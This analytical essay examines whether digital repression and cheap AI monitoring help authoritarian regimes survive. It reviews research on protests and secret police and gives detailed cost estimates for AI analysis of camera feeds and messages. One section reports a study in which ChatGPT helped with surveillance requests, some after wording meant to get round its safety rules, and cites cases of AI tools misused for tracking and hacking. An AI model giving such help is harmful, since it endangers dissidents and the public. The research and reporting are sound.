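Only the first score measures surveillance, and all six rise and fall together so closely that it is hard to separate the effect of monitoring from that of censorship. This matters because the tools can work against each other. A government that shuts down the internet can no longer read what people write on it. The scores also depend on the experts' judgement. The rating for internet shutdowns correlates at only 0.15 and 0.27 with two outside counts of shutdowns, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Frantz and colleagues think this is partly because the counts include local shutdowns, such as those in Kashmir, while the experts are judging the whole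 country.

The table gives their main results for 2001 to 2017. One unit on the index is slightly more than a standard deviation.

| Outcome in a given year | Usual chance | Change with one more unit of digital repression |
|---|---|---|
| Any anti-government protest, same regime over time | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | about 1.3 points lower |
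| Regime collapse, same regime over time | 3.7% | close to zero, not significant |

The protest estimate accounts for population, how long the leader had been in power, and the government's technical capacity. It uses the previous year's index because knowing how a year ended may influence experts' ratings of it. The ratings for Tunisia fell sharply in 2011, for example, because protesters had overthrown the government that January.

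The researchers use Cambodia as their example of how this works. Thousands of people protested after a fraudulent election in July 2013. The government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for critics online, and gave itself new powers over telecoms firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But police also shot and killed striking garment workers in January 2014, and a court dissolved the main opposition party in November 2017, so it is hard to say how much the digital measures contributed.

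Frantz and colleagues found that when a regime's digital repression rose from one year to the next, torture and political killings tended to rise as well. They think monitoring helps governments decide whom to arrest, and cite Egypt, where the authorities reportedly put spying software on dissidents' phones and then arrested at least 33 people. In principle, digital repression could instead replace violence, since a government that stops crowds from forming has less reason to shoot at them, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that prevention helps to explain the worldwide decline in violent abuses. Digital repression and violence may have risen together because a government that decides to crack down will probably increase both. V-Dem's experts also supplied both the ratings of digital repression and the main measure of violence, and an expert who has come to think worse of a government may rate it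 worse on both.

### Why the two collapse estimates differ

A fall of 1.3 points is about a third of the usual risk. At an annual risk of 3.7%, a regime has a 47% chance of lasting another 20 years, and at 2.4% it has a 62% chance. If digital repression caused that difference, it would be an important reason why some dictatorships last.

Repressive regimes differ from others in many ways that could also affect their survival. Suppose one government scores 2 for repression every year and has a 1% yearly risk of falling, while another scores 0 and has a 5% risk. Comparing them suggests that each unit of repression cuts the risk by two percentage points. But the first government may also have oil money, a loyal army and no organised opposition. Following each regime over time removes such lasting differences, and when Frantz and colleagues did this, the effect disappeared. Even the comparison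 between regimes was not statistically significant when they used two more conventional methods.

The comparison over time is limited too, because many regimes' scores barely changed between 2000 and 2017 and only 41 regimes collapsed. Rulers also tend to tighten control when they are in danger, which would make repression look less useful than it is. So a result close to zero doesn't show that digital repression fails to protect regimes.

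The protest result, a fall of five points from 58%, is a reduction of about 9%. Protests and elections together account for a little under half of recent collapses. As a rough estimate, if digital repression made both of these endings 9% less likely, the yearly risk of collapse would fall from 3.7% to about 3.55%. That change is far too small to detect with 41 collapses, and it is about a ninth of the difference between regimes. The effect could be larger if digital repression mainly stops the few protests that can bring down a government. Otherwise, most of the difference between regimes probably has other causes.

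### How dictatorships end

Monitoring the public is most useful to a ruler whose main threat is the public. Coups used to be a bigger threat than protests. Of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16%, according to Frantz and colleagues. Of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended 9% and protests ended 23%, the same share as elections. Some of those elections took place during mass protests, so popular pressure probably ended more than 23%. The recent percentages are based on only about four coups and nine or ten protests.

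The ways African autocrats leave office have changed in the same direction. According to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, coups and assassinations accounted for 70% of autocrats' departures in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 1989, and 25% between 1990 and 2021. The share due to elections, term limits and other popular pressure rose from 25% to 68%. These figures count leaders, not regimes, so they include presidents who handed power to a chosen successor.

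The shift makes cheap mass surveillance more valuable to dictators than it would have been in 1970, but the shift may not last. Soldiers have since taken power in Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries. A ruler who fears his own officers needs to watch a few hundred people closely. He could always afford to do that, but he has trouble finding watchers who won't join the plot.

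### Huawei's customers

Governments that can't build surveillance systems can buy them, often from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Carter and Carter studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 to see whether the recipients then became more repressive than they would otherwise have been.

The recipients were poorer and more populous than other countries, so a simple comparison would mislead. Carter and Carter instead used generalised synthetic control, which estimates how repression tends to change over time from countries that received nothing. It then fits that pattern to each recipient's record before its first project and forecasts how repressive the recipient would have been without the technology. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened. The table shows this effect on V-Dem's scales for countries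 that received at least $1 million.

| Kind of repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.40 | 0.08, not significant |
| Shutting down the internet | 0.43 | −0.13, not significant |
| Monitoring social media | 0.40 | 0.20, not significant |
| Arresting people for what they post | 0.21 | −0.18, not significant |

The average autocracy scores about 2.2 points higher than the average democracy on blocking websites, so an increase of 0.40 is nearly a fifth of the gap. Other Chinese aid and weapons transfers had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the experts rated countries worse just for being China's partners. General growth in internet and phone connections had no effect either.

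Carter and Carter conclude that the effect depends on a country's political institutions, because courts, journalists and civil society groups restrain governments in democracies. This is convincing for shutdowns and website blocking, but less so for monitoring, the outcome most relevant to surveillance. The estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies, and both are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Democratic governments may well have used the equipment to watch people more, even if not to arrest them.

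Elected leaders have misused such technology. Huawei staff reportedly helped Zambia's security forces under President Edward Lungu to intercept journalists' encrypted messages, and to locate and arrest the journalists. In Uganda, Huawei engineers reportedly helped the police break into the phone of Bobi Wine, the singer who became President Yoweri Museveni's main challenger. Huawei denied the allegations. Lungu still lost the 2021 election and left office. Museveni won re-election that year, but he had many other ways to win, including arresting Wine during the campaign.

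The study measures repression, not survival, so it can't show whether Huawei's customers lasted longer. One of the largest authoritarian buyers was Tunisia under Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who lost power in 2011. The study also can't show which products mattered, because the contracts are mostly secret and range from phone networks to courses for students.

Technology may matter less than the institutions that use it. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (Daminov 2024) compared 83 non-democratic regimes to find which combinations of conditions reliably go with high levels of surveillance, censorship and disinformation. Widespread use of the internet and social media was not enough to produce them, and a history of violent repression mattered more. This fits Pei's view that governments can import China's cameras but not its ruling party, though governments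 that already have an experienced secret police don't need such a party.

### Protests that never happen

In March 2011 Zimbabwe's government heard that the opposition was planning a march, sent out riot police and arrested the organisers, and nobody marched. In August 2018 soldiers there fired on crowds after a disputed election, in front of foreign cameras. Most data on repression would record the second event much more fully than the first.

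*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a government prevents protests by whether the ones that still take place come as a surprise. In its model, the opposition can plan a protest openly, plan it secretly, which is harder, or stay at home. The government blocks any protest that looks likely enough. A government that is good at prevention would block the protests it saw coming, so only unexpected ones should take place. If people can announce a march on Monday and hold it on Saturday, the government can't be preventing much.

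The test used alerts that a security company sends to business travellers, which often warn of protests in advance. A month counts as preventive unless the alerts warned of a protest beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index rose by an average of 0.37 in the six months after governments tightened control in a set of well-documented episodes of martial law and emergency rule. In Thailand it stayed high for part of 2015 after martial law officially ended, which matches what Thai observers reported.

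A country with no protests because its people are content would look the same as one where fear prevents them. Andirin and colleagues reduce this problem by following each country over time and checking that their results hold when they control for whether any protest took place. Some of the problem remains, because people may also become more content over time.

They found that when government revenue rose by 10%, the share of preventive months rose by about 1.3 percentage points, while growth in the economy as a whole had no clear effect. Higher world prices for a country's commodity exports, which few governments can influence, also led to more prevention, but not to more violence against protests. This is some of the best evidence that cost limits prevention. If it does, cheaper software should have a similar effect to extra revenue. But the measured effect is modest, and the index includes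 closing public squares as well as surveillance. A government with more oil money can also buy off people who would otherwise protest.

Prevention also appeals to rulers because other governments seldom punish it. In the month after a government suppressed a protest, the chance that foreign powers announced sanctions over human rights or democracy was about 1.2%, compared with a usual 0.65%. Prevention did not raise the chance, though the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant. If this pattern is real, sanctions give rulers a reason to invest in surveillance.

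### What earlier secret police achieved

Most of the evidence on surveillance by people predates the internet. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024), which covers 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010, finds that countries had less protest in the years when they had a secret police force. The difference was larger than the drop in protest in Poland after communism ended or in South Africa after its first free election.

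The estimate became less precise when the researchers looked only at changes within regimes. Frantz and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied regime collapse. Dictators rarely create or abolish a secret police force while in power, so most of the evidence comes from changes of regime, when much else changes too. The measure is also crude, because it treats a force of a few hundred officers the same as Romania's Securitate, which had 450,000 informers by 1989, about one for every 50 people.

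By contrast, *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* linked having more secret police officers in communist Poland to more protest, though less sabotage. The study covered 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia and counted failure to turn up for "voluntary" Saturday work as sabotage. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. To estimate the officers' effect, the study used the number of local Catholic priests whom the secret police had recruited as spies as an instrumental variable. Recruiting priests brought in more police, and the researchers argued that which municipalities had priests who gave in was largely a matter of chance.

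In 2024 the researchers published a correction to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* because they had left their control variables out of the second half of this calculation. With the controls included, the estimated effect on protest fell from 0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The case that surveillance provokes protest now depends mainly on the simpler comparison between places and on interviews with former dissidents. Surveillance may still provoke protest, since the corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, but the evidence is much weaker than it seemed. The estimated effect on sabotage became slightly stronger, so the finding that secret police deterred hidden resistance still stands.

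The Stasi's effects on East Germans outlasted the state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's former district borders after reunification. East Germany was highly centralised, and its 15 districts had almost no political power of their own, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how heavily to recruit informers. Neighbouring counties in different districts could therefore have similar people and the same laws but quite different numbers of informers.

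Where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher (more than a third of the average), people trusted strangers less, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They were less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. They earned €84 less a month, spent more time unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, and lower educational attainment seems to explain much of the economic losses.

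This shows that informers did lasting harm, but that harm could either help or hurt a regime's survival. Distrust makes it harder for people to organise, which helps the ruler, but it also makes them poorer, which gives them more to complain about. Xu's surveys in China suggest that software damages trust less than informers do. If so, automated surveillance might do a society less of this harm, but it would also leave people with more of the trust they need to plan a protest.

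### Regimes that fell and regimes that held

Regimes that heavily monitored their citizens have often collapsed. The East German regime fell in 1989 even though the Stasi had informers in most of the small opposition groups. The Stasi knew who the dissidents were, but could do little about the tens of thousands of ordinary people who left through Hungary that summer, or the 70,000 who marched in Leipzig on 9 October. The security forces there held back, and the Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not step in. Romania's government fell two months later, when the army changed sides.

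More recent cases are easier to compare because they have scores for digital repression. The table ranks each regime among the 89 that Frantz and colleagues scored, based on its average score between 2000 and 2017. A rank of 1 is the most repressive.

| Regime | Rank | Challenge | Security forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 3 | Protests, 2010–11 | Army did not defend the president | Fell |
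| Sudan | 11 | Protests, 2018–19 | Army removed the president | President fell |
| Iran | 12 | Protests, January 2026 | Shot demonstrators in huge numbers | Survived the protests |
| Bangladesh | 14 | Protests, 2024 | Police killed hundreds, then the army refused to go on | Fell |
| Syria | 19 | Rebel offensive, 2024 | Army disintegrated | Fell |
| Belarus | 71 | Protests, 2020 | Stayed loyal | Survived |

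In Bangladesh, students first protested against quotas for government jobs. Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet for several days in July 2024 and the police fired on crowds, which turned a dispute about jobs into a movement to remove her. She fled to India on 5 August. Her government had plenty of equipment for intercepting calls and messages, but the protesters protested openly and there were too many of them to arrest.

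Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had several competing intelligence agencies with a long record of torturing people they identified. According to a study by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, cited by Frantz and colleagues, the government killed more selectively where it could monitor the internet than where it could not. But the rebels who took Damascus in December 2024 had organised in a part of the country that Assad did not control. They reached the capital in under two weeks, facing conscripts who mostly would not fight, while Assad's allies Russia, Iran and Hezbollah were busy with other wars.

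Iran's rulers had survived large protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022 before those of January 2026. Each time, enough of the security forces were willing to use violence. Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power in Belarus for the same reason, and with Russian support, although his regime had scored low for digital repression.

The table leaves out any uprisings that surveillance may have prevented, in Saudi Arabia or Turkmenistan for example, so it can't show that soldiers decide the outcome and surveillance doesn't matter. Security forces also tend to desert rulers who are already losing, so their disloyalty may be as much a result of a regime's weakness as a cause of it.

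Counting how many of the most repressive regimes have fallen is also weak evidence about whether surveillance keeps regimes in power. Domestic opponents have overthrown at least five of the top 20 since 2000. If heavy surveillance cut a regime's yearly risk of collapse from 3.7% to 2.4%, about nine out of 20 heavily monitored regimes would still fall over 25 years, instead of about 12. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three, so a list of collapses is compatible with surveillance being very useful to dictators or no use at all.

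### Data that would settle the question

Waiting for more regimes to fall would take too long. Suppose half the world's dictatorships used one unit more digital repression than the other half, and this cut their yearly risk of falling from 3.7% to 2.4%. Researchers would need about 5,500 years of observations, summed across regimes, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. With about 60 dictatorships at a time, that would take around 90 years.

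Researchers could learn more quickly by studying protests, arrests of organisers and defections by officials, which happen more often than regimes collapse. They would also need a measure of surveillance separate from censorship and shutdowns. Procurement contracts with dates and descriptions, like those Beraja and colleagues found in China, would provide one if other governments published them or somebody leaked them.

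Researchers would still need a case where some governments got the technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how threatened they felt. American sanctions on Chinese suppliers might provide one. A government whose supplier lost access to advanced chips in 2020 may have received its system years later than a neighbour that ordered from another firm. If protests grew faster in the countries that had to wait, surveillance would be the likely explanation for the difference.

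The archives of fallen regimes could show how much surveillance helped them while they were in power. Syrian intelligence files came to light after Assad fled, and the Stasi's have been open for decades. Historians could compile a list of strikes, escapes and underground groups from memoirs and church records, then count how many the secret police knew about in advance and how many they stopped. That would measure how well the police prevented such activity, including cases where they knew everything and the regime still fell.

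## How far AI lowers the cost of monitoring

Researchers have barely begun to measure how language models affect crime or dissent. But AI companies publish their prices, so it is fairly easy to estimate what a government would pay for automated monitoring.

### Watching cameras

Companies charge for language models by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word, and models that accept pictures convert those into tokens too. If a model looks at one frame from a street camera every ten seconds, and each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, it processes 8,640 frames, or 8.64 million tokens, a day. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model for routine work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At that price, the input from one camera costs 86 cents a day, or about $315 a year, and the input from 10,000 cameras costs about $3.15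 million a year.

If one person watched 20 feeds, 10,000 cameras would need 500 posts. Staffing a post day and night takes about five people, so the city would employ 2,500 watchers. At $50,000 each, they would cost $125 million a year, 40 times as much as the software. Bankston and Soltani argued that courts should intervene when tracking became ten times cheaper. The software would also check each feed more often, since a person with 20 feeds can give each one only three seconds a minute.

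The price is realistic for images. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that accepts images, cost between $0.063 and $0.14 per million tokens in December 2026 at the providers listed in *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) estimates that processing the footage from every CCTV camera in the United States would cost $30 billion a year, or $300 per camera if there are 100 million.

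The cost depends heavily on which model analyzes the footage and how often. The table gives the yearly cost of monitoring 10,000 cameras at OpenAI's and Google Cloud's list prices.

| Model and price per million tokens | One frame a minute | One every ten seconds | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 | $0.5 million | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $0.25 | $1.3 million | $7.9 million | $79 million |
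| GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 | $11 million | $63 million | $631 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, $10 | $53 million | $315 million | $3.2 billion |

At one frame every ten seconds, any model that costs less than about $4 per million tokens is cheaper than the human watchers. An agency could also have a cheap model, Luna, look at every frame and pass one in a hundred to a more expensive model, Astra. That would cost about $6.3 million, twice the price of Luna alone.

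The cheapest kind of monitoring, which checks one frame every ten seconds, is much better at detecting a gathering than a theft. A thief who snatches a bag in three seconds would have less than a one-in-three chance of appearing in a frame. A group that gathers outside a courthouse for five minutes would appear in 30 frames.

The table assumes that the model judges each frame alone, but a single frame can't show whether a man outside a ministry has been there for ten seconds or three hours. If the model reread an average of an hour of earlier frames with each new one, the bill would be about 37 times higher, even with OpenAI's 90% discount on material a model has recently read. For 10,000 cameras that is $117 million, nearly as much as the human watchers would cost. If the model instead wrote a short note on each frame and reread the notes, the bill would be a little more than double the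 original, but anything missing from the notes would be lost.

Someone also has to check what the software flags. The 10,000 cameras produce 86.4 million frames a day. If the software wrongly flags one frame in 10,000, and a person needs two minutes to dismiss each mistake, checking would take 60 staff and cost $3 million a year, about as much as the computing. At one frame in 1,000, checking would cost $30 million, and at one in 250 the whole system would cost as much as the watchers it replaced. Paying for a better model can therefore save money. Replacing Luna with Flash-Lite would cost less than $5 million more a year, and if the switch halved an error rate of one in 1,000, it would save $15 million in wages.

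These comparisons use American wages. If watchers and checkers earned $3,000 a year, the 2,500 watchers would cost $7.5 million, a little more than twice the $3.3 million for the software and its 60 checkers. A poor dictatorship may therefore save much less by replacing its watchers, especially if most of them are unpaid, like China's ordinary informants. But no city employs 2,500 people to watch 10,000 cameras. The software would mostly do work that nobody does now, so it would increase surveillance rather than reduce spending.

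### Reading messages

Text is even cheaper to monitor. Suppose 50 million people each produce 13,000 tokens a day, or about 10,000 words. That is more than most people type, so it could include some of what they say on the phone. Luna could read all of it for $65,000 a day. That is about $24 million a year, or 47 cents a person. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day could read what 12 people produce, so the same job would take more than four million readers.

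For a country the size of East Germany, which had 91,000 full-time Stasi staff, the reading would cost about $8 million a year. (The Stasi's staff did a great deal besides reading, of course.)

Monitoring speech requires transcribing it first, which can cost more than reading the transcript. Google counts a second of audio as 25 tokens in its live service, and its Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite model costs $0.30 per million tokens, so an hour of speech costs 2.7 cents to process. Processing an hour a day from each of the 50 million people would cost nearly $500 million a year, about 20 times as much as reading the text. Dedicated transcription software is probably cheaper, and the government could listen only to people it already suspects. If they made up 1% of the population, the cost would fall to about $5 million a year.

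The best models are also expensive for this job. Having Astra read everything would cost about $2.4 billion a year, or $47 a person. But if Luna read everything and passed 1% of the text to Astra, the total would be about $47 million a year.

Bostrom's panopticon, in which everybody wears a camera and microphone, would cost more than this. He assumed $140 per person per year, but one picture every ten seconds would cost $315 per person per year at Luna's price, without sound. Most countries still can't afford that for every citizen, though they may be able to soon.

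### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI has fallen 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

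The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after AI first reaches that level, at 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. The slower rate is probably the better guide for surveillance, because models have been able to summarise a message or describe a photograph for several years.

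Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold, and cites another study that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. Differences in the tests, and in how long ago models first did well on them, probably explain much of the disagreement.

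| If prices fall each year by | 10,000 cameras now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | $3.15 million | $1 million | $310,000 |
| 4.7-fold | $3.15 million | $670,000 | $140,000 |
| 13-fold | $3.15 million | $240,000 | $19,000 |

Recent price cuts have been at least as steep. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% on 30 July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens, while cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on American companies. The old price must therefore have been about $1. GPT-6 Luna came out in September at $0.10, so the bill for the cameras fell from about $32 million to $3 million in two months.

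Some of the fall in price may not last. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in January 2027. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be due to this subsidy. An agency that always wants the best model may not save anything. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the most advanced models had gone up.

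The checking would cost $3 million a year even if the computing were free. For a system like this one, reducing mistakes now matters more than making tokens cheaper, though cheaper tokens might help indirectly by letting an agency afford a more accurate model.

### What language models can do as monitors

Cheap reading is useful only if the models understand what they read. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) offers some evidence. It tested whether ChatGPT would help people build and plan surveillance, including camera networks, profiles of individuals and covert recording. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 requests in plain language, and with eight more when they were retried with wording meant to get round its safety rules. It also helped with 40 of another 55 requests that used such wording from the start. Of those 40 answers, 35 contained neither a legal or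 ethical caution nor a less intrusive alternative.

The requests were hand-picked, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some were ordinary engineering questions that a legitimate security firm might ask, such as how to run face recognition on 500 cameras. ChatGPT was least likely to help with plain requests to automate a whole monitoring operation with little human review (it helped with two of seven). The study suggests that an agency without good engineers can get a lot of free advice, but it doesn't show how well the resulting systems would work.

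Hussain's check on the scoring gives a better idea of how well models can monitor. Two language models judged whether each of ChatGPT's 110 answers gave substantial help, and a person had already judged the same answers. Claude agreed with the person on 93.6% to 95.5% of the answers and GPT-5 on 84.5% to 92.7%. The higher figures came from instructions that explained how to judge an answer that refused and then helped anyway. The task is quite close to a censor's job of reading a text and deciding whether it fits a description.

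A 5% error rate would make screening a whole population unworkable. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of 50 million people every day, and each case took half an hour to check, the government would need about 260,000 reviewers, almost three times the Stasi's full-time staff. But Hussain's cases were unusually hard, and most disagreements were over borderline answers. A message about dinner is much easier to recognize as harmless, so the error rate on ordinary messages should be far lower.

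Researchers have also tested what language models can work out about people from their online posts. Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as where the writers lived and how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and it was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used models to link accounts that belonged to the same person. At a setting where 90% of the links it reported were correct, their software found up to 68% of the true links, while the best older method found almost none.

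One wrong link in ten would be a serious problem if police arrested people on this evidence. The share of wrong links would probably be higher in a search of a whole country, because a larger pool contains more people who resemble the writer. Governments can often avoid the problem by ordering a platform to hand over the user's phone number. Identifying people from their writing would help most with exiles and people who post on foreign sites, where governments can't give such orders.

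OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned show that officials want models to do this work. Some of the users it banned in February 2025 over their protest-monitoring tool had also asked ChatGPT to analyse screenshots of announcements of Uyghur rights protests. In October 2025 OpenAI described more accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including one whose user asked for help planning a system to track Uyghurs' travel. The reports record what people asked for, so they don't prove that anyone built the systems or that the systems worked.

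### What stays expensive

A government can read messages cheaply only if it can get hold of them. Many popular apps encrypt messages so that even the company running the app can't read them, and breaking into a phone costs far more than reading what is on it. In 2016 the Israeli spyware company NSO Group was asking governments for $650,000 to break into ten iPhones, plus a setup fee. That works out to $65,000 a phone before the fee, compared with 47 cents for a year's reading. AI might make break-ins cheaper too. Hussain cites a report that hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to break into Mexican government systems and take data on more than 100 million people.

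Cameras also cost more than the software that analyses their pictures. American police have typically paid Flock about $3,000 a year for each plate reader, nearly ten times what it would cost to have Luna analyse a camera's pictures. This difference favours governments that already have cameras, or can connect to ones that shops and residents have paid for, as Atlanta's police did.

Records are most useful to a government when it can join them up. Sania and colleagues found that centralising administrative data was one of the things that helped authoritarian uses of AI. Agencies had collected the data for other purposes, and the police then used it. Joining records is easy where everyone has a national identity number that appears on every record. Without one, software has to work out whether the M. Khan with a phone contract is the M. Khan who pays tax in another town. If it got 1% of these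 matches wrong while joining five databases on 50 million people, it would make two million wrong links. Language models should be good at this sort of matching, but a government would still have to get its agencies to share their records.

Checking alerts is expensive for text as well as video. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day in a population of 50 million, it would make 5,000 mistakes a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take about 520 staff and cost $26 million a year, slightly more than reading the text. A ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can skip the checks, but the mistakes would make people less loyal to him.

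Acting on the results costs the most. Pei found that Chinese local authorities may assign five people to watch one target around sensitive dates. If software picked out one person in 1,000 to be watched this way all year, a country of 50 million would need 250,000 watchers. At $50,000 each, they would cost $12.5 billion, about 500 times as much as reading everybody's messages.

| Task for a country of 50 million | Yearly cost | Main assumption |
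|---|---|---|
| Reading everyone's messages | $24 million | $0.10 per million tokens |
| Checking wrong alerts | $26 million | One person in 10,000 wrongly flagged each day |
| Watching the people picked out | $12.5 billion | One person in 1,000, five watchers each |

A government can reduce that last cost by watching fewer people, and AI helps by making it cheaper to choose whom to watch. With good information, police might need to follow one person in 50,000 rather than one in 1,000, which would bring the cost down to $250 million. They could also use software to do some of the tracking through phones and cameras, or refuse a suspect a train ticket instead of sending officers. So far, AI has made it much cheaper to find people than to stop them. That helps a government whose opponents are few and easy to arrest, but one facing a crowd of 100,000 still needs soldiers or police.

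One reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work done with AI to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because the price of a benchmark answer excludes retries, checks and human approval before anyone acts on the answer. That is probably right for a careful police force, which has to be able to defend an arrest in court.

### Who can afford it

Almost any government could pay for the software. A country of five million people could read its citizens' messages for about $2.4 million a year at Luna's price, less than the price of one fighter jet. A city could start with 100 cameras for about $32,000 a year.

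OpenAI can close customers' accounts, and customers have to let it process their data. Neither limit applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. At least eight companies also rent out access to one such model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash. According to OpenAI, the monitoring tool it came across in February 2025 appeared to run on an open-weight model from Meta, so closing the accounts would have taken away the developers' coding assistant but not the model the tool ran on.

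Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. That gap doesn't matter to an agency that only needs to sort messages or describe pictures.

Reading 13,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people means processing about 7.5 million tokens a second. A data-centre chip running a small model could plausibly read 20,000 tokens a second, though this varies a lot with the model and the chip. At that speed, the agency would need about 380 chips, which would cost about $11 million at $30,000 each, plus buildings, power and engineers. The 10,000 cameras would need about 50 chips. Export controls could make chips harder to buy, but a determined government could probably get this few through a middleman.

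A rich businessman or a political party could now also afford the $24 million a year that surveillance on this scale costs, but they would still need access to the messages. Such a system would be easiest to set up for people who already control the data, such as an interior minister, the head of an intelligence agency or the owner of a country's main phone network. A small staff could run it within an existing budget, so a security chief might be able to use it against rivals in his own government without telling them.

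## Whether findings about crime carry over to political control

Crime is about 13% lower on average in areas with cameras than in comparable areas without them, and the most effective schemes usually add live monitoring, patrols or other measures. An effect of that size on dissent would give a dictator useful but minor help. However, the estimate may not carry over to protest. Unlike most burglars, most protesters care very much how many others take part. Organisers are also much rarer than thieves. A ruler gains when people are too frightened to do legal things, and he may be able to punish a protester just by changing a database entry.

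### Protesters wait for one another

A large crowd protects the people in it, because the police can't arrest everyone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds a simple model on this. In it, each person has a threshold, the number of others he must see join in before he does.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then raises the threshold of 1 to 2, and nobody joins the first rioter. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, although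 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Surveillance might deter some people from joining a protest. The table shows how many people still act, on average, when surveillance deters some of them at random. It compares 100 burglars, who each decide alone, with two crowds of 100 potential protesters.

| Number deterred | Burglars | Crowd with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | Crowd with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49 |
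|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 50 | 99 |
| 10 | 90 | 8 | 89 |

In the first crowd, deterring the person with threshold 60 stops the protest at 60 people. Deterring one person at random therefore halves turnout on average, and deterring ten nearly ends the protest. In the second crowd, somebody else almost always fills the gap, so protest falls about as much as burglary does. Nobody can see other people's thresholds, so a government can't know which crowd its capital resembles.

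Surveillance could also make everyone slightly more cautious. If the 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, everybody ends up protesting. If surveillance then raises each threshold by two, only about four people do. Face recognition could plausibly raise thresholds in this way, because it weakens the protection a crowd gives. The police can film a march, let everyone go home and arrest people over the following weeks. According to *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, governments increasingly use such tools to raise the personal cost of being seen at a protest, and protesters respond by shielding themselves.

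There is some direct evidence that surveillance works by changing what people expect of others. Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes an experiment in which Chinese students read about a university that moved students into a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in rent. The participants expected 43.7% of their fellow students to join a complaint to the education ministry. Reading that the university monitored students digitally cut this by 15.8 percentage points. It also made the participants less willing to complain themselves. According to a statistical test, this was because they expected fewer others to join, not because of distrust. The contrast was starker than most real changes in surveillance, because the control group read that the university didn't know who took part.

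### How a small mistake can start a revolution

A small change in thresholds can also work against a regime. If thresholds in the bell-curve crowd fall by two, from an average of 27 to 25, the number of protesters rises from about four to 100. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses a related model to explain why revolutions so often come as a surprise. In the model, people have a private preference about who should govern and a public one, which they adjust to suit the risks. Hiding the private one is uncomfortable, so when opposing the regime becomes a little safer, those who dislike it most switch sides first. Their switching makes it safer for the next group.

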